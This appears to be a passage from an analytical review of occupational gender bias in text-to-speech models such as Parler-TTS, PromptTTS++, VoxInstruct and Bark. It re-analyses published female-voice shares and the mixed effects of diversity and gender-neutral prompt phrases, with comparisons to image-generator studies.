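"Sheriff" is the most surprising entry in the tables. Law enforcement is stereotypically male, yet the female share was 99.0 per cent in Large v1, 96.8 in Mini v1, 74.2 in Mini v0.1 and 96.2 in Mini Expresso, close to the figures for "nurse". The share for "police officer" was only 14.8 per cent in Mini v0.1 and 39.2 in Mini Expresso, so the pattern does not extend to police work in general.

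Most people would picture a manicurist as a woman, but "manicurist" scored 61.0 per cent in Large v1 and 52.8 in Mini v1, below each model's default. "Hairdresser" reached 88.4 and 77.6 per cent in the same two models.

Kuan and Lee don't explain these results. Spelling might play a role, since "sheriff" begins with "she" and "manicurist" with "man". The text encoder splits some words into pieces, and a piece that is also a gendered word might carry that word's associations. "Manager" also fits, with a lower female share than "supervisor" in all four models (32 points lower in Large v1). This is only a guess based on a few hand-picked words. An easy first check would be to see how Flan-T5 splits them.

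Other apparent exceptions depend on the comparison. Compared with "person", which gave a woman's voice 92.6 per cent of the time in Large v1, "firefighter" (94.8), "police officer" (94.2), "chief executive" (93.4) and "welder" (92.0) have almost no effect. They suggest a bias towards women in jobs associated with men only when compared with the default of 75.7 per cent. The model gives most people a woman's voice once the prompt mentions a person, whether or not it names one of these occupations.

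Closely related jobs can also differ by more than stereotypes would predict. In Mini Expresso, the female share is 78.2 per cent for "kindergarten teacher", 74.1 per cent for "preschool teacher" and 40.2 per cent for "elementary school teacher". A developer who tested only one of these job titles would be misled about how the model treats teachers of young children.

### Emotion and speaking rate

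Occupation affected the speaker's apparent gender much more than it affected delivery. In Large v1, the average speaking rate for the six occupations in the table above ranged only from 12.1 to 12.3 phonemes per second. The other three models showed similarly small differences, in line with Kuan and Lee's finding that occupation had no significant effect on speaking rate or emotion.

The case is a little weaker for emotion. In Large v1, the software labelled 21.4 per cent of the "fisherman" recordings and 30.2 per cent of the "nurse" recordings as sad. If the samples were independent, that gap would be about three times its standard error. It might come from the voices themselves, for instance if the software labels women's voices as sad more readily than men's. Mini v1 shows a much smaller gap, 27.6 against 30.0 per cent. Whatever its cause, the nine-point gap in Large v1 is small next to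 the 89-point difference in gender.

### Two models with other habits

The results so far come from one family of models. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues tested PromptTTS++ and VoxInstruct as well as a large and a small Parler-TTS. Their first prompts each contained a single descriptor, either one of 27 careers, a high or low social status, or one of 40 personality traits. The table gives the average female share for each group of careers and the share for each status, in per cent.

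| | VoxInstruct | PromptTTS++ | Parler-TTS Large | Parler-TTS Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten female-leaning careers | 73 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Six mixed careers | 71 | 45 | 98 | 88 |
| Eleven male-leaning careers | 70 | 3 | 77 | 63 |
| High status | 72 | 0 | 83 | 72 |
| Low status | 37 | 12 | 25 | 75 |

PromptTTS++ splits occupations by gender almost completely. "Midwife" produced only female voices and "electrician" only male ones. A hundred requests for an electrician would probably not produce a single female voice, which wasn't true of any occupation in Kuan and Lee's tables.

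Chen and colleagues sorted the careers by the models' own output, so the group averages may exaggerate the contrast. They used the same three groups for all four models, and the groups fit PromptTTS++ so closely that its output probably played a large part in forming them. Sorting can't create the extreme shares, though.

The female share of VoxInstruct's voices barely differs between the occupation groups, averaging 70 to 73 per cent. The model does respond to descriptions of status, which a test on occupations alone would have missed. Its female share fell from 72 per cent for high status to 37 per cent for low status. Each status result rests on 100 recordings, but a difference of 35 points is well beyond chance.

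Parler-TTS produces mostly female voices, as in Kuan and Lee's results for the v1 models. The text of *The Binding Effect* reports a female share of at least 73 per cent even for male-associated jobs, but the table gives an average of 63 per cent for Mini. The clear exception is low status, where the female share fell to 25 per cent for Large but was still 75 per cent for Mini.

PromptTTS++ tends to produce male voices when the prompt doesn't mention a career. Its average share of female voices was 20 per cent or less for each of the five broad personality dimensions, and zero for traits related to neuroticism. The ten female-leaning careers therefore override a strong tendency towards male voices.

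The overall levels were similar in a larger test. For their October paper, Chen and colleagues ran 2,600 career prompts through each uncorrected model. The share of female voices was 88.5 per cent in Parler-TTS Large, 79.4 in Parler-TTS Mini, 53.2 in PromptTTS++ and 61.4 in VoxInstruct. Weighting the March groups by size gives about 90, 81, 48 and 71 per cent, respectively. The two sets of figures differ by about ten points for VoxInstruct and by about five points or less for the other models.

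Individual occupations are less stable. Kuan and Lee's figures for "electrician" were 62.8 per cent in Large v1 and 88.8 in Mini v1. *The Binding Effect* reported almost exactly the reverse, with 86 for the large model and 63 for the small one. The small model appears to be Mini v1, since Mini v0.1 gives most occupations a man's voice. Both teams used the same classifier, but their templates and spoken sentences were different. A single occupation's share is a result for one model with one set of prompts, and it may not hold for another set.

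### When the occupation is in the spoken text

*Who Gets the Mic?* found much less bias in Bark, but Bark is a different kind of system because it takes no style prompt. Unless the user selects a preset speaker, the only clue to the voice is the text to be spoken, so the researchers had to put the occupation in that text.

The researchers wrote 26 sentences, each with a different profession for the speaker, and ran each one ten times. One example is "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer". A classifier labelled the voices, and the researchers also listened to the recordings because Bark sometimes produced poor or incomplete audio.

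About 60 per cent of the voices were female, both for professions associated with women and for those associated with men. A test of whether one group ranked higher than the other showed no sign of a systematic difference (*p* = 1.0). *Who Gets the Mic?* reports a varied mix of voices for 17 of the 26 professions. For the other nine, at least seven recordings out of ten had voices of the same gender, which was female for eight professions and male for one.

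Nine is no more than chance would produce. If every profession had a 60 per cent chance of a female voice on each run, about 11 of the 26 would reach seven out of ten for one gender or the other. As a better check, the researchers looked for preferences that appeared in two rounds, and found seven. "Mechanic" was consistently male, while "hairdresser", "librarian", "teacher", "analyst", "CEO" and "cook" were consistently female. The last three go against the stereotype. Chance would produce about four such repeats, nearly all female, so only "mechanic" gives even weak evidence of a real preference.

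Bark does pick up gender from text when the clue is strong enough. When the researchers added a name, as in "My name is David", 80 per cent of the sentences with a woman's name got a female voice, and 89 per cent of those with a man's name got a male one. A failure to use the words therefore cannot fully explain why Bark shows no occupational bias.

However, the researchers adapted their sentences from WinoBias, which pairs a stereotypically male profession with a stereotypically female one. If Bark responds to both words, the effects of "designer" and "developer" in the example sentence could cancel out. A second experiment avoided this by using one gender-associated word at a time, as in "I am a provider". The female share averaged 65 per cent for words associated with women and 50 per cent for words associated with men, a statistically significant difference. But many of those words, such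 as "housewife" and "guy", are more explicitly gendered than job titles, so the experiment doesn't show whether cancellation hid an occupational bias in the first one.

The number of recordings also limits what the study could detect. With 260 in total, and assuming an even split between the two groups of professions, it could easily miss a gap of less than about 12 points. A three-point gap like VoxInstruct's would have been undetectable, though an effect as large as the one in PromptTTS++ would have been hard to miss.

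The Bark result doesn't contradict the findings on Parler-TTS. "Act like a nurse" was a request in Parler-TTS's style prompt, which determines the voice, while "I work as a nurse" was text for Bark to speak. A system might reasonably respond more strongly to the request, but these studies can't show that this explains the difference, because the models, training data and sentences also differ. One could isolate the effect of position by leaving Parler-TTS's style prompt empty, putting "I work as a nurse" in the content prompt, and comparing the result with that of "Act like a nurse". None of these studies made that comparison.

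Because of this difference in set-up, Bark also has no place for an added instruction. If a user typed "paying attention to diversity" into its text box, Bark would treat the phrase as text to be spoken.

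## What "paying attention to diversity" does

The first correction Kuan and Lee tried was adding "paying attention to diversity" to the end of the style prompt. They did this for 27 occupations in all four versions of Parler-TTS and published the female share with and without the phrase. The phrase doesn't mention gender, and a user might type it without knowing how the model works.

The effect depended heavily on the model. The table averages the published female shares separately for ten jobs associated with men (fisherman, electrician, plumber, barber, carpenter, mechanic, manager, mechanician, butcher and laborer) and for the other 17, most of them associated with women, such as nurse, nanny and secretary.

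| | Men's jobs, before | Men's jobs, after | Women's jobs, before | Women's jobs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large v1 | 46.1 | 67.2 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Mini v1 | 60.3 | 81.0 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| Mini v0.1 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 49.7 | 40.4 |
| Mini Expresso | 43.9 | 43.2 | 85.2 | 84.8 |

In Large v1 and Mini v1, the phrase made female voices more common in nearly every job, including jobs that already had almost no male voices. In Mini v0.1, it made female voices less common in the women's jobs and barely affected the men's. In Mini Expresso, the averages hardly moved, but some jobs changed a lot, in both directions.

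### Female shares before and after

These are the results for the ten men's jobs, where most of the movement in the v1 models took place:

| | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman | 10.4 → 45.8 | 50.4 → 79.8 | 15.4 → 15.2 | 39.1 → 46.8 |
| Electrician | 62.8 → 76.4 | 88.8 → 91.0 | 10.4 → 11.6 | 31.6 → 32.6 |
| Plumber | 53.0 → 73.0 | 63.6 → 80.6 | 13.4 → 13.4 | 43.8 → 34.7 |
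| Barber | 32.6 → 41.6 | 54.0 → 70.2 | 15.8 → 16.8 | 43.4 → 48.1 |
| Carpenter | 40.8 → 63.4 | 52.0 → 76.8 | 12.2 → 16.4 | 40.4 → 45.8 |
| Mechanic | 58.8 → 73.0 | 52.4 → 75.2 | 8.8 → 14.4 | 40.4 → 38.0 |
| Manager | 61.2 → 84.2 | 64.0 → 87.4 | 17.8 → 20.2 | 46.6 → 47.2 |
| Mechanician | 54.2 → 81.6 | 56.2 → 80.4 | 10.6 → 13.4 | 53.4 → 49.3 |
| Butcher | 31.0 → 45.2 | 54.0 → 78.8 | 12.8 → 16.2 | 46.4 → 32.8 |
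| Laborer | 56.4 → 87.4 | 68.0 → 89.6 | 21.8 → 22.2 | 54.1 → 57.1 |

The phrase worked best for "fisherman" in Large v1, where the share of female voices rose from one in ten to nearly half. "Butcher" and "barber" also improved. But the phrase made the split less even for "plumber" and "laborer". "Plumber" was already close to even at 53.0 per cent and rose to 73.0, while "laborer" went from about nine women for every seven men to about seven women for every man.

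In Large v1, the phrase left the share of female voices for nurses unchanged at 99.4 per cent, or three male voices in 500. Across all 17 women's jobs, the number of male voices fell from 134 to 89 out of 8,500, so the phrase slightly worsened the imbalance where it was already most extreme.

Mini v1 shows the same pattern more clearly, because six of its men's jobs started within seven points of parity. "Fisherman" went from 50.4 to 79.8 per cent female, and the other five ended between 70 and 81 per cent female. In the women's jobs, male voices dropped from 487 to 268 out of 8,500. Of the 27 occupations, only "social worker" became less female, by four recordings.

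With Mini v0.1, the female share instead fell in 16 of the 17 women's jobs and rose by less than a point in the other, "editor". The fall brought "nanny" close to parity, from 68.0 to 51.2 per cent, but "fashion designer" was already below parity at 39.6 per cent and dropped to 25.8. The female share stayed below 23 per cent in all the men's jobs, where an increase was most needed.

Adding the phrase didn't shift Mini Expresso's results in a clear direction. The share for "butcher" fell from 46.4 to 32.8 per cent, while the share for "paralegal" rose from 59.3 to 70.5, and both ended further from parity. The gap between "barber" and "butcher" grew from three points to fifteen. Without the phrase, the shares for "butcher" and "paralegal" already varied a lot between templates, with intervals of ±9.0 and ±10.2 points. The published results with the phrase aren't broken down by template, so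 one or two templates could account for much of these changes.

### How many occupations moved closer to parity

If "diversity" means an even mix of male and female voices, the instruction should bring each occupation closer to 50 per cent. The last two columns count only the occupations whose distance from parity changed by at least six percentage points, which is roughly the change needed to rule out chance near 50 per cent.

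| | Closer | No change | Further | Closer by 6+ points | Further by 6+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large v1 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Mini v1 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 11 |
| Mini v0.1 | 17 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Mini Expresso | 19 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The phrase looks useful in Mini v0.1 and Mini Expresso if we count the occupations that moved closer to parity, but many of those improvements are tiny. In Mini Expresso, 12 of the 19 are smaller than two points, and "secretary" and "teacher" each moved only 0.2 points closer. In Mini v0.1, "secretary" counts as closer because it went from 4.3 points above parity to 4.0 points below.

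The v1 models improved for few occupations, and the only meaningful gains were for "fisherman", "butcher" and "barber" in Large v1. "Nanny" also counts as an improvement in Large v1, but only because one of the 500 recordings had a male voice, where none had before. Mini v1 improved only for "social worker", and that change was small.

A six-point threshold can also miss changes that matter. The female share for "editor" in Large v1 rose only from 95.8 to 99.0 per cent, but the number of male voices fell from 21 to 5. Counting such cases wouldn't make the phrase look more effective at reducing bias, since nearly all the changes in the v1 models where the female share was already highest were towards even more women.

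Averaging the distances from parity over all 27 occupations avoids the need for a threshold. By this measure, the phrase worsened the gender imbalance in the two v1 models, raising the average from 35.4 to 38.5 points in Large v1 and from 31.7 to 41.0 in Mini v1. It made little overall difference in the other two models. The average fell from 23.5 to 22.2 in Mini v0.1 and stayed at 24.9 in Mini Expresso.

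### Why Kuan and Lee's summary differs

Kuan and Lee conclude almost the opposite about the models. They write that the phrase reduces bias, "particularly in Large-V1 and Mini-V1", but warn that its effects are inconsistent and that it sometimes amplifies or reverses a bias.

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline used to measure bias. Kuan and Lee measure it from the control group rather than from parity, and the default share in Large v1 is 75.7 per cent. When "plumber" rises from 53.0 to 73.0 per cent, it moves 20 points further from parity but almost reaches the default. For the ten men's jobs in Large v1, the average distance from the default fell from 29.6 to 13.9 points, a substantial improvement by their measure.

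But the choice of target can't fully explain the summary. Compared with the default, 11 of the 27 occupations moved closer to the target in Large v1, 7 in Mini v1, 20 in Mini v0.1 and 17 in Mini Expresso. The average distance over all 27 fell by 5.5 points in both Large v1 and Mini v0.1, but by only about 0.1 in Mini v1. By this standard the phrase did well in Large v1, but equally well in Mini v0.1, which the summary doesn't single out.

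The signs of the published scores probably explain the rest. As printed, a score is generally positive when the female share rises, whether or not the bias has shrunk. Female shares rose in nearly every job in the v1 models, so 47 of their 54 scores against the empty prompt are positive. In Mini v0.1, 15 of the women's jobs have negative scores, although all 15 moved closer to the default. Anyone who takes positive scores as improvements would conclude that Large v1 and Mini v1 were the successes, as the summary does.

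One comparison supports what Kuan and Lee say about Mini v1. Their third control group, the scenery sentences, averages 82.6 per cent female in that model. The ten men's jobs were on average 23.5 points from that figure without the phrase and 5.7 points with it, so the phrase removed most of the difference. However, using this baseline means treating a woman's voice for more than four in five people as the ideal.

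The number of reversals also depends on the standard. Only five of the 108 results changed sides relative to parity: "carpenter" in Large v1, "mechanician" in Mini Expresso, and "secretary", "housekeeper" and "social worker" in Mini v0.1. Fourteen changed sides relative to the default, eight of them in Mini v1. Several of these reversals are trivial, such as "electrician" in Large v1, which finished 0.7 points past the default.

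### Whether the phrase only weakens the occupation

A simple explanation would be that extra words dilute the prompt. "Nurse" then has less influence on the voice, which drifts back towards what the model would produce without an occupation. In log-odds, where *L* stands for the log-odds of a female voice, this would mean

*L*(after) = *L*(before) + *k* × [*L*(default) − *L*(before)]

where *k* is the fraction of the gap that the phrase closes, somewhere between 0 and 1. If this is right, every occupation should move towards the default, none should pass it, and *k* should be similar for all of them.

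Mini v0.1 fits this fairly well. Its default is 12.2 per cent, and the phrase moved 16 of the 17 women's jobs towards that figure, with none passing it. The table gives the fraction of the gap closed for eight of these jobs.

| Mini v0.1 | Before | After | Fraction of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwife | 86.6 | 72.8 | 23% |
| Nurse | 76.2 | 61.6 | 22% |
| Nanny | 68.0 | 51.2 | 26% |
| Flight attendant | 61.0 | 54.6 | 11% |
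| Housekeeper | 58.2 | 45.0 | 23% |
| Social worker | 51.0 | 41.0 | 20% |
| Fashion designer | 39.6 | 25.8 | 41% |
| HR professional | 26.0 | 24.6 | 8% |

The median for all 17 is 22 per cent. The spread is wide, but sampling error accounts for some of it, especially for jobs such as "HR professional" that started fairly near the default.

The results for men's jobs in Mini v0.1 help to rule out the alternative that the phrase makes every voice more likely to be male. If the phrase had shifted the log-odds for "fisherman" by as much as it did for "nurse", the female share would have dropped from 15.4 to about 8.4 per cent, but it dropped only to 15.2. "Fisherman" was already close to the default, so the job title had little influence for the phrase to weaken. Across the ten men's jobs, however, the average female share rose by about two points, slightly away from the default, which dilution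 can't explain.

Taken alone, some results for Large v1 would be convincing evidence that the instruction works. The female shares for "plumber" and "mechanic" both rose to 73.0 per cent, just short of the default of 75.7, and "electrician" ended at 76.4. The shares for "fisherman", "carpenter", "butcher" and "barber" also moved towards the default but did not reach it.

"Laborer", though, rose from 56.4 per cent to 87.4 per cent, well above the default, and "manager" and "mechanician" also rose above it. In Mini v1, where the default is 71.4 per cent, eight of the ten men's jobs did the same. "Laborer" started only 3.4 points below the default and finished 18.2 points above it.

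The women's jobs are an even bigger problem for this explanation. Nearly all of them started with more female voices than the default, so a weaker occupational cue should have produced more male voices. Instead, male voices fell by a third in Large v1 and by almost half in Mini v1.

The phrase appears to shift the v1 models towards female voices generally, and more for men's jobs than for women's. When each group's average female share is converted to log-odds, the increase is 0.87 for men's jobs and 0.41 for women's jobs in Large v1, and 1.03 and 0.62 in Mini v1. The phrase might instead pull voices towards a particular level, such as the female share it would produce without any occupation. Kuan and Lee didn't measure that share, but it would have to be extremely high, because the phrase raised "editor" to 99.0 per cent in Large v1 and "nanny" from 98.0 to 100 per cent in Mini v1.

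The gap between the two groups shrank from 52 to 32 percentage points in Large v1 and from 34 to 16 in Mini v1, so the voice became a weaker clue to the job. But much of the narrowing occurred because the women's jobs were already near 100 per cent and had little room to rise. In log-odds, the gap narrowed by only 11 per cent in Large v1 and 17 per cent in Mini v1, compared with 30 per cent in Mini v0.1.

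Dilution doesn't fit Mini Expresso's results well either. "Butcher" moved towards the default of 20.8 per cent, but ten other jobs, including "paralegal" and "fisherman", moved away from it, and the gap between men's and women's jobs stayed at about 41 points.

Even in Mini v0.1, the weakening might come from adding words, whatever their meaning, since Kuan and Lee didn't test an unrelated phrase.

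### Unequal effects on different jobs

The phrase moved "fisherman" by 35 points in Large v1 but did not move "nurse". Some of that difference is a ceiling effect, since "nurse" was already at 99.4 per cent and could hardly go higher. If the ceiling explained the whole difference, the phrase would shift the log-odds for each job by about the same amount.

The shifts vary widely between jobs. In Large v1, the shift is about 2.0 for "fisherman", 0.9 for "plumber" and 0.4 for "barber", and none of these jobs started near the ceiling. "Fisherman" ended at 45.8 per cent female and "barber" at 41.6, but "barber" would have reached 78 per cent if it had shifted as much as "fisherman".

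The difference between the shifts for "fisherman" and "barber" is unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 independent samples for each share, it is more than seven times its standard error. Even if the shared templates made each set of 500 only as informative as 50 independent samples, the difference would still be more than twice its standard error.

Even without any conversion, jobs that started from almost the same share ended at different shares. In Large v1, "laborer" rose from 56.4 to 87.4 per cent, while "mechanic" rose from 58.8 to 73.0. In Mini v1, "barber" and "butcher" both started at 54.0 per cent and ended at 70.2 and 78.8. The pattern seems to hold near the ceiling too, though counts of male voices there are small. In Large v1, "teacher" went from 25 male voices to 19, while "editor" went from 21 to 5.

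Distance from the default doesn't predict the size of the shift either. In Large v1, the phrase closed 21 per cent of the log-odds gap for "barber" and 60 per cent for "fisherman". For "laborer", the shift was 191 per cent of the gap, which moved the share far past the default.

Among the ten men's jobs, "fisherman", "laborer", "manager" and "mechanician" had the four largest shifts in both v1 models. "Barber" ranked last in Large v1 and second to last in Mini v1. This suggests that the differences between jobs come partly from how the phrase combines with particular job titles and not only from random variation. The two models may have learned similar associations from their similar training data. The order doesn't hold in Mini v0.1, where "fisherman" hardly moved and "mechanic" had the largest shift of the ten.

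A developer who spot-checks the phrase could therefore reach almost any conclusion, depending on the occupation tested. Testing "fisherman" in Large v1 would suggest that the phrase works, "nurse" that it does nothing, and "laborer" that it backfires.

### The March 2026 claim about diversity prompts

In the abstract of *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues say they demonstrate that generic diversity prompting is "insufficient to override these entrenched patterns", meaning the biases that arise when a prompt combines several cues. In the introduction, they say that conventional prompting doesn't resolve these biases and that inserting contextual attributes is more feasible.

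The paper gives no results for a diversity prompt and doesn't say how one would be worded. It describes 13,300 recordings, 6,900 made from single descriptors and 6,400 from combinations. The researchers checked a random tenth of their recordings by ear, and that tenth came to 1,330, so there seem to be no other recordings from a separate test of diversity prompts.

No later version with the missing figures seems to have appeared. Chen and colleagues still cited the March preprint in an October 2026 paper, and the added instruction they tested in the October paper was about leaving the speaker's gender unspecified, not about diversity. The March statement may well be true, but without figures it doesn't count as a second experiment alongside Kuan and Lee's.

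Kuan and Lee's results make the claim plausible, since a phrase that fails with a single occupation seems unlikely to work with a more complicated description. But they tested the phrase only with single occupations and only in Parler-TTS, and there are no published figures for it in PromptTTS++ or VoxInstruct.

It is also unclear whether the phrase increases variety in other traits, such as age or accent. Kuan and Lee's female shares don't measure this, and Lin and colleagues measured speaker variety only with descriptions that contained no request for diversity.

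## Instructions that mention gender

The diversity instruction doesn't mention gender, so a more explicit phrase might work better. Kuan and Lee tried two on the same 27 occupations and the same four versions of Parler-TTS. Chen and colleagues tested a third in their October 2026 paper and also tried it on PromptTTS++ and VoxInstruct. All three phrases only indicate that the job doesn't determine the speaker's gender, without requesting a man's or a woman's voice.

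### "Recognizing that this occupation can be male or female"

A human reader would take this phrase as close to a request for parity. In Mini v0.1, it raised the share of female voices for "fisherman" from 15.4 to 94.6 per cent (from 77 to 473 out of 500). In Mini Expresso, the share rose from 39.1 to 98.0 per cent. Both models went past parity, from mostly men's voices to almost only women's.

The table shows the female share for six occupations before and after the instruction, then averages for the two groups of jobs from the previous section.

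| | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman | 10.4 → 62.0 | 50.4 → 92.4 | 15.4 → 94.6 | 39.1 → 98.0 |
| Plumber | 53.0 → 74.0 | 63.6 → 95.6 | 13.4 → 96.6 | 43.8 → 98.0 |
| Manager | 61.2 → 95.8 | 64.0 → 97.0 | 17.8 → 95.6 | 46.6 → 97.8 |
| Teacher | 95.0 → 95.4 | 90.6 → 95.2 | 28.4 → 97.4 | 70.3 → 97.6 |
| Nurse | 99.4 → 98.4 | 99.2 → 94.8 | 76.2 → 95.0 | 97.2 → 98.2 |
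| Midwife | 99.4 → 86.8 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 86.6 → 92.0 | 100.0 → 96.4 |
| Ten men's jobs (average) | 46.1 → 84.2 | 60.3 → 95.0 | 13.9 → 95.9 | 43.9 → 98.4 |
| 17 women's jobs (average) | 98.4 → 95.6 | 94.3 → 95.7 | 49.7 → 95.7 | 85.2 → 98.5 |

With the phrase added, 30 of the 108 results (27 occupations in four models) went from a male majority to a female one: 18 in Mini v0.1, eight in Mini Expresso and four in Large v1. Mini v1 had no such changes because all 27 occupations already had a female majority. No occupation still had a male majority in any model, and the lowest female share was 58.6 per cent, for "barber" in Large v1.

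Reversals also occurred outside men's jobs. Mini v0.1 had given men's voices to most of its paralegals, editors and HR professionals, but the phrase raised the female share above 96 per cent for all three. Measured from the default share, however, "fisherman" didn't reverse in this model. Its female share was already slightly above the default of 12.2 per cent, and the phrase raised it another 79 points.

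The phrase worked in the sense that occupation almost stopped affecting the speaker's gender in the three Mini models, but nearly all the voices were female. The share of female voices was between 92.0 and 99.4 per cent for every job in all three models. In Mini v0.1, the gap between the averages for men's and women's jobs shrank from 36 points to 0.2, and "midwife" went from the most female of the 27 jobs to the least.

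Such uniform results suggest that the phrase itself sets the female share at about 95 per cent or more, whatever job comes before it. Adding the same phrase to a prompt such as "Act like a person" would help test this, but Kuan and Lee published results only for occupations.

The phrase had less uniform effects on Large v1. "Fisherman" and "barber" moved closer to parity, while "mechanician" went from 54.2 to 98.6 per cent female. Large v1 was also the only model in which the phrase made men's voices noticeably more common in the women's jobs, from 134 to 372 out of 8,500. Most of the 372 were in three occupations. "Veterinarian" fell from 98.8 to 80.0 per cent female, "midwife" from 99.4 to 86.8 and "assistant" from 96.8 to 89.4.

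Kuan and Lee report the shift towards women in the men's jobs, but they also write that this wording "primarily mitigates bias in Mini-V1". The published shares don't support that claim by either main standard. Mini v1's average distance from parity across the 27 occupations grew from 31.7 to 45.5 points, and its average distance from the default grew from 19.8 to 24.1. The problem with the signs of the mitigation scores, described earlier, may explain this discrepancy.

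### "If all individuals can be [occupation] irrespective of their gender"

With this wording, a prompt for a nurse becomes roughly "Act like a nurse if all individuals can be nurse irrespective of their gender", so the text encoder receives the stereotyped word twice. The sentence is also odd because, read literally, it makes the request depend on whether people of any gender can be nurses.

| | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
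|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman | 10.4 → 66.8 | 50.4 → 71.6 | 15.4 → 24.2 | 39.1 → 53.6 |
| Plumber | 53.0 → 97.8 | 63.6 → 81.6 | 13.4 → 45.6 | 43.8 → 76.2 |
| Manager | 61.2 → 99.2 | 64.0 → 91.4 | 17.8 → 42.2 | 46.6 → 76.1 |
| Teacher | 95.0 → 100.0 | 90.6 → 91.0 | 28.4 → 34.6 | 70.3 → 67.0 |
| Nurse | 99.4 → 100.0 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 76.2 → 65.4 | 97.2 → 95.0 |
| Midwife | 99.4 → 99.8 | 99.0 → 99.2 | 86.6 → 77.6 | 100.0 → 99.4 |
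| Ten men's jobs (average) | 46.1 → 94.1 | 60.3 → 81.5 | 13.9 → 39.3 | 43.9 → 71.2 |
| 17 women's jobs (average) | 98.4 → 99.7 | 94.3 → 95.8 | 49.7 → 43.1 | 85.2 → 81.3 |

Large v1 gave the worst result. With the phrase, more than 95 per cent of the voices were female for eight of the ten men's jobs, and the number of male voices across the 17 women's jobs fell from 134 in 8,500 to 22. All 500 voices were female for six occupations, including "teacher" and "nurse". Without the phrase, this was true only of "nanny".

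Kuan and Lee's best result with an added instruction came from Mini v0.1. Seven of the ten men's jobs rose from between 8.8 and 17.8 per cent female to between 42.2 and 46.9. Several women's jobs ended almost exactly at parity, including "nanny" (68.0 to 49.8) and "receptionist" (65.6 to 49.6). Across all 27 occupations, the average distance from parity fell by about half, from 23.5 to 11.5 points, and 22 occupations moved closer to parity.

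The instructions worked less well for some jobs. The female share for "barber" rose only from 15.8 to 18.8 per cent, while the share for "flight attendant" overshot, falling from 61.0 to 39.6 per cent. "Flight attendant" is one of seven women's jobs in Mini v0.1 that went from a female majority to a male one, though the reversal is trivial for "nanny" and "receptionist". In Mini Expresso, seven men's jobs went from a male majority to a female one. "Electrician" changed the most, from 31.6 to 82.0 per cent female.

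Another reason for caution about Mini v0.1 is that its results aren't broken down by template. An average of 46 per cent might mean that each template produces a fairly even mix, or that some produce mostly women and others mostly men. In the second case, a user who only ever used "Act like a" would hear mostly one gender.

Three men's jobs, "fisherman", "barber" and "laborer", had the smallest shifts in log-odds in both Mini v0.1 and Mini Expresso. With the diversity instruction, "fisherman" and "laborer" were among the jobs that shifted most in the v1 models. An occupation that shifts little with one wording in one model may therefore shift a lot with another wording in another model.

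Kuan and Lee judge that this wording reduced bias more strongly in Large v1, but measured against parity, it increased bias most in that model. Measured against the default share, Large v1 improved slightly, with the average distance falling from 25.3 to 22.6 points. Mini v0.1 got worse, from 24.7 to 29.5 points, because moving the men's jobs towards parity took them further from the model's low default share.

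### The image experiment behind the wording

Kuan and Lee adapted this phrase from research on image generators. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) asked whether adding a statement of an ethical principle to a prompt would make the pictures more varied. They wrote 246 prompts covering 25 professions, eight items to wear (such as a suit or makeup) and three wedding scenes. They generated nine images per prompt with each of minDALL·E, DALL·E-mini and Stable Diffusion.

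They scored each set of images by the imbalance between men and women in each profession, added up over all professions:

score = Σ |men − women| / Σ (men + women)

The score is 0 if every profession has equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if every profession has only one gender. With only nine images per profession, a model that drew men and women with equal probability would still score about 0.27 by chance.

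Bansal and colleagues included two principles with no bearing on gender, to see what adding any ethical statement would do. These are the scores for professions when CLIP, a model that matches images to text, judged the gender:

| Added to "a photo of a [profession]" | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a [profession] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
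| "if all genders can be a [profession]" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The "irrespective" wording lowered the imbalance in all three models, which made it a reasonable choice for an experiment on speech. But in DALL·E-mini, an irrelevant statement about compassion lowered it more, and in minDALL·E that statement produced more than half the improvement that the "irrespective" wording did. Some of the apparent effect of an ethical phrase may therefore come from changing the prompt at all. Stable Diffusion gives the clearest support for the gender phrases, because both of them lowered the imbalance while both irrelevant statements raised it.

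CLIP's gender labels matched those of human judges only 78 to 85 per cent of the time, so Bansal and colleagues also had people label some of the images. With limited resources, they did this for only two professions, "police officer" and "doctor", so each score is based on at most 18 images. By these labels, the "irrespective" wording improved Stable Diffusion's score from 0.82 to 0.68, but the remark about honesty improved it more, to 0.53. For minDALL·E, the gender wording made the score slightly worse, from 0.50 to 0.56.

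The gender phrase also reversed some biases. With it, Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers, and DALL·E-mini drew men when the prompt asked for a person wearing makeup. When the researchers kept "if all individuals can be a police officer" but removed "irrespective of their gender", DALL·E-mini went back to drawing men, so those last words seem to matter. The researchers found the full phrase only once in the training-data captions they searched, and they did not establish how the model had come to respond to it.

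The phrase also reduced the average number of usable images that Stable Diffusion drew of police officers and doctors, from 8.5 out of nine to three. The model often put several people in one picture, so the judges could not assign a single gender.

Bansal and colleagues were studying how models respond to such phrases, and said they were not recommending them as a practical way to reduce bias. Kuan and Lee borrowed the wording but not the irrelevant statements.

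### Fairness prompts in newer image models

Better models haven't made the effect much more predictable. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested five newer systems on five occupations. Their longer prompt included "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". They generated ten images for each combination of model, occupation and prompt, and people labelled them.

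The instruction took Grok-2 from no women to all women for both "CEO" and "software engineer". In Imagen 4.0, the share of women rose from 0 to 90 per cent for "software engineer" and fell from 100 to 40 per cent for "nurse". DALL·E 3 already drew mostly women for "CEO", and the instruction raised their share from 70 to 100 per cent. In FLUX.1-dev, the share of women rose from 0 to 43 per cent for "software engineer", which is close to parity, but fell from 56 to 33 per cent for "CEO", which is further from parity than before.

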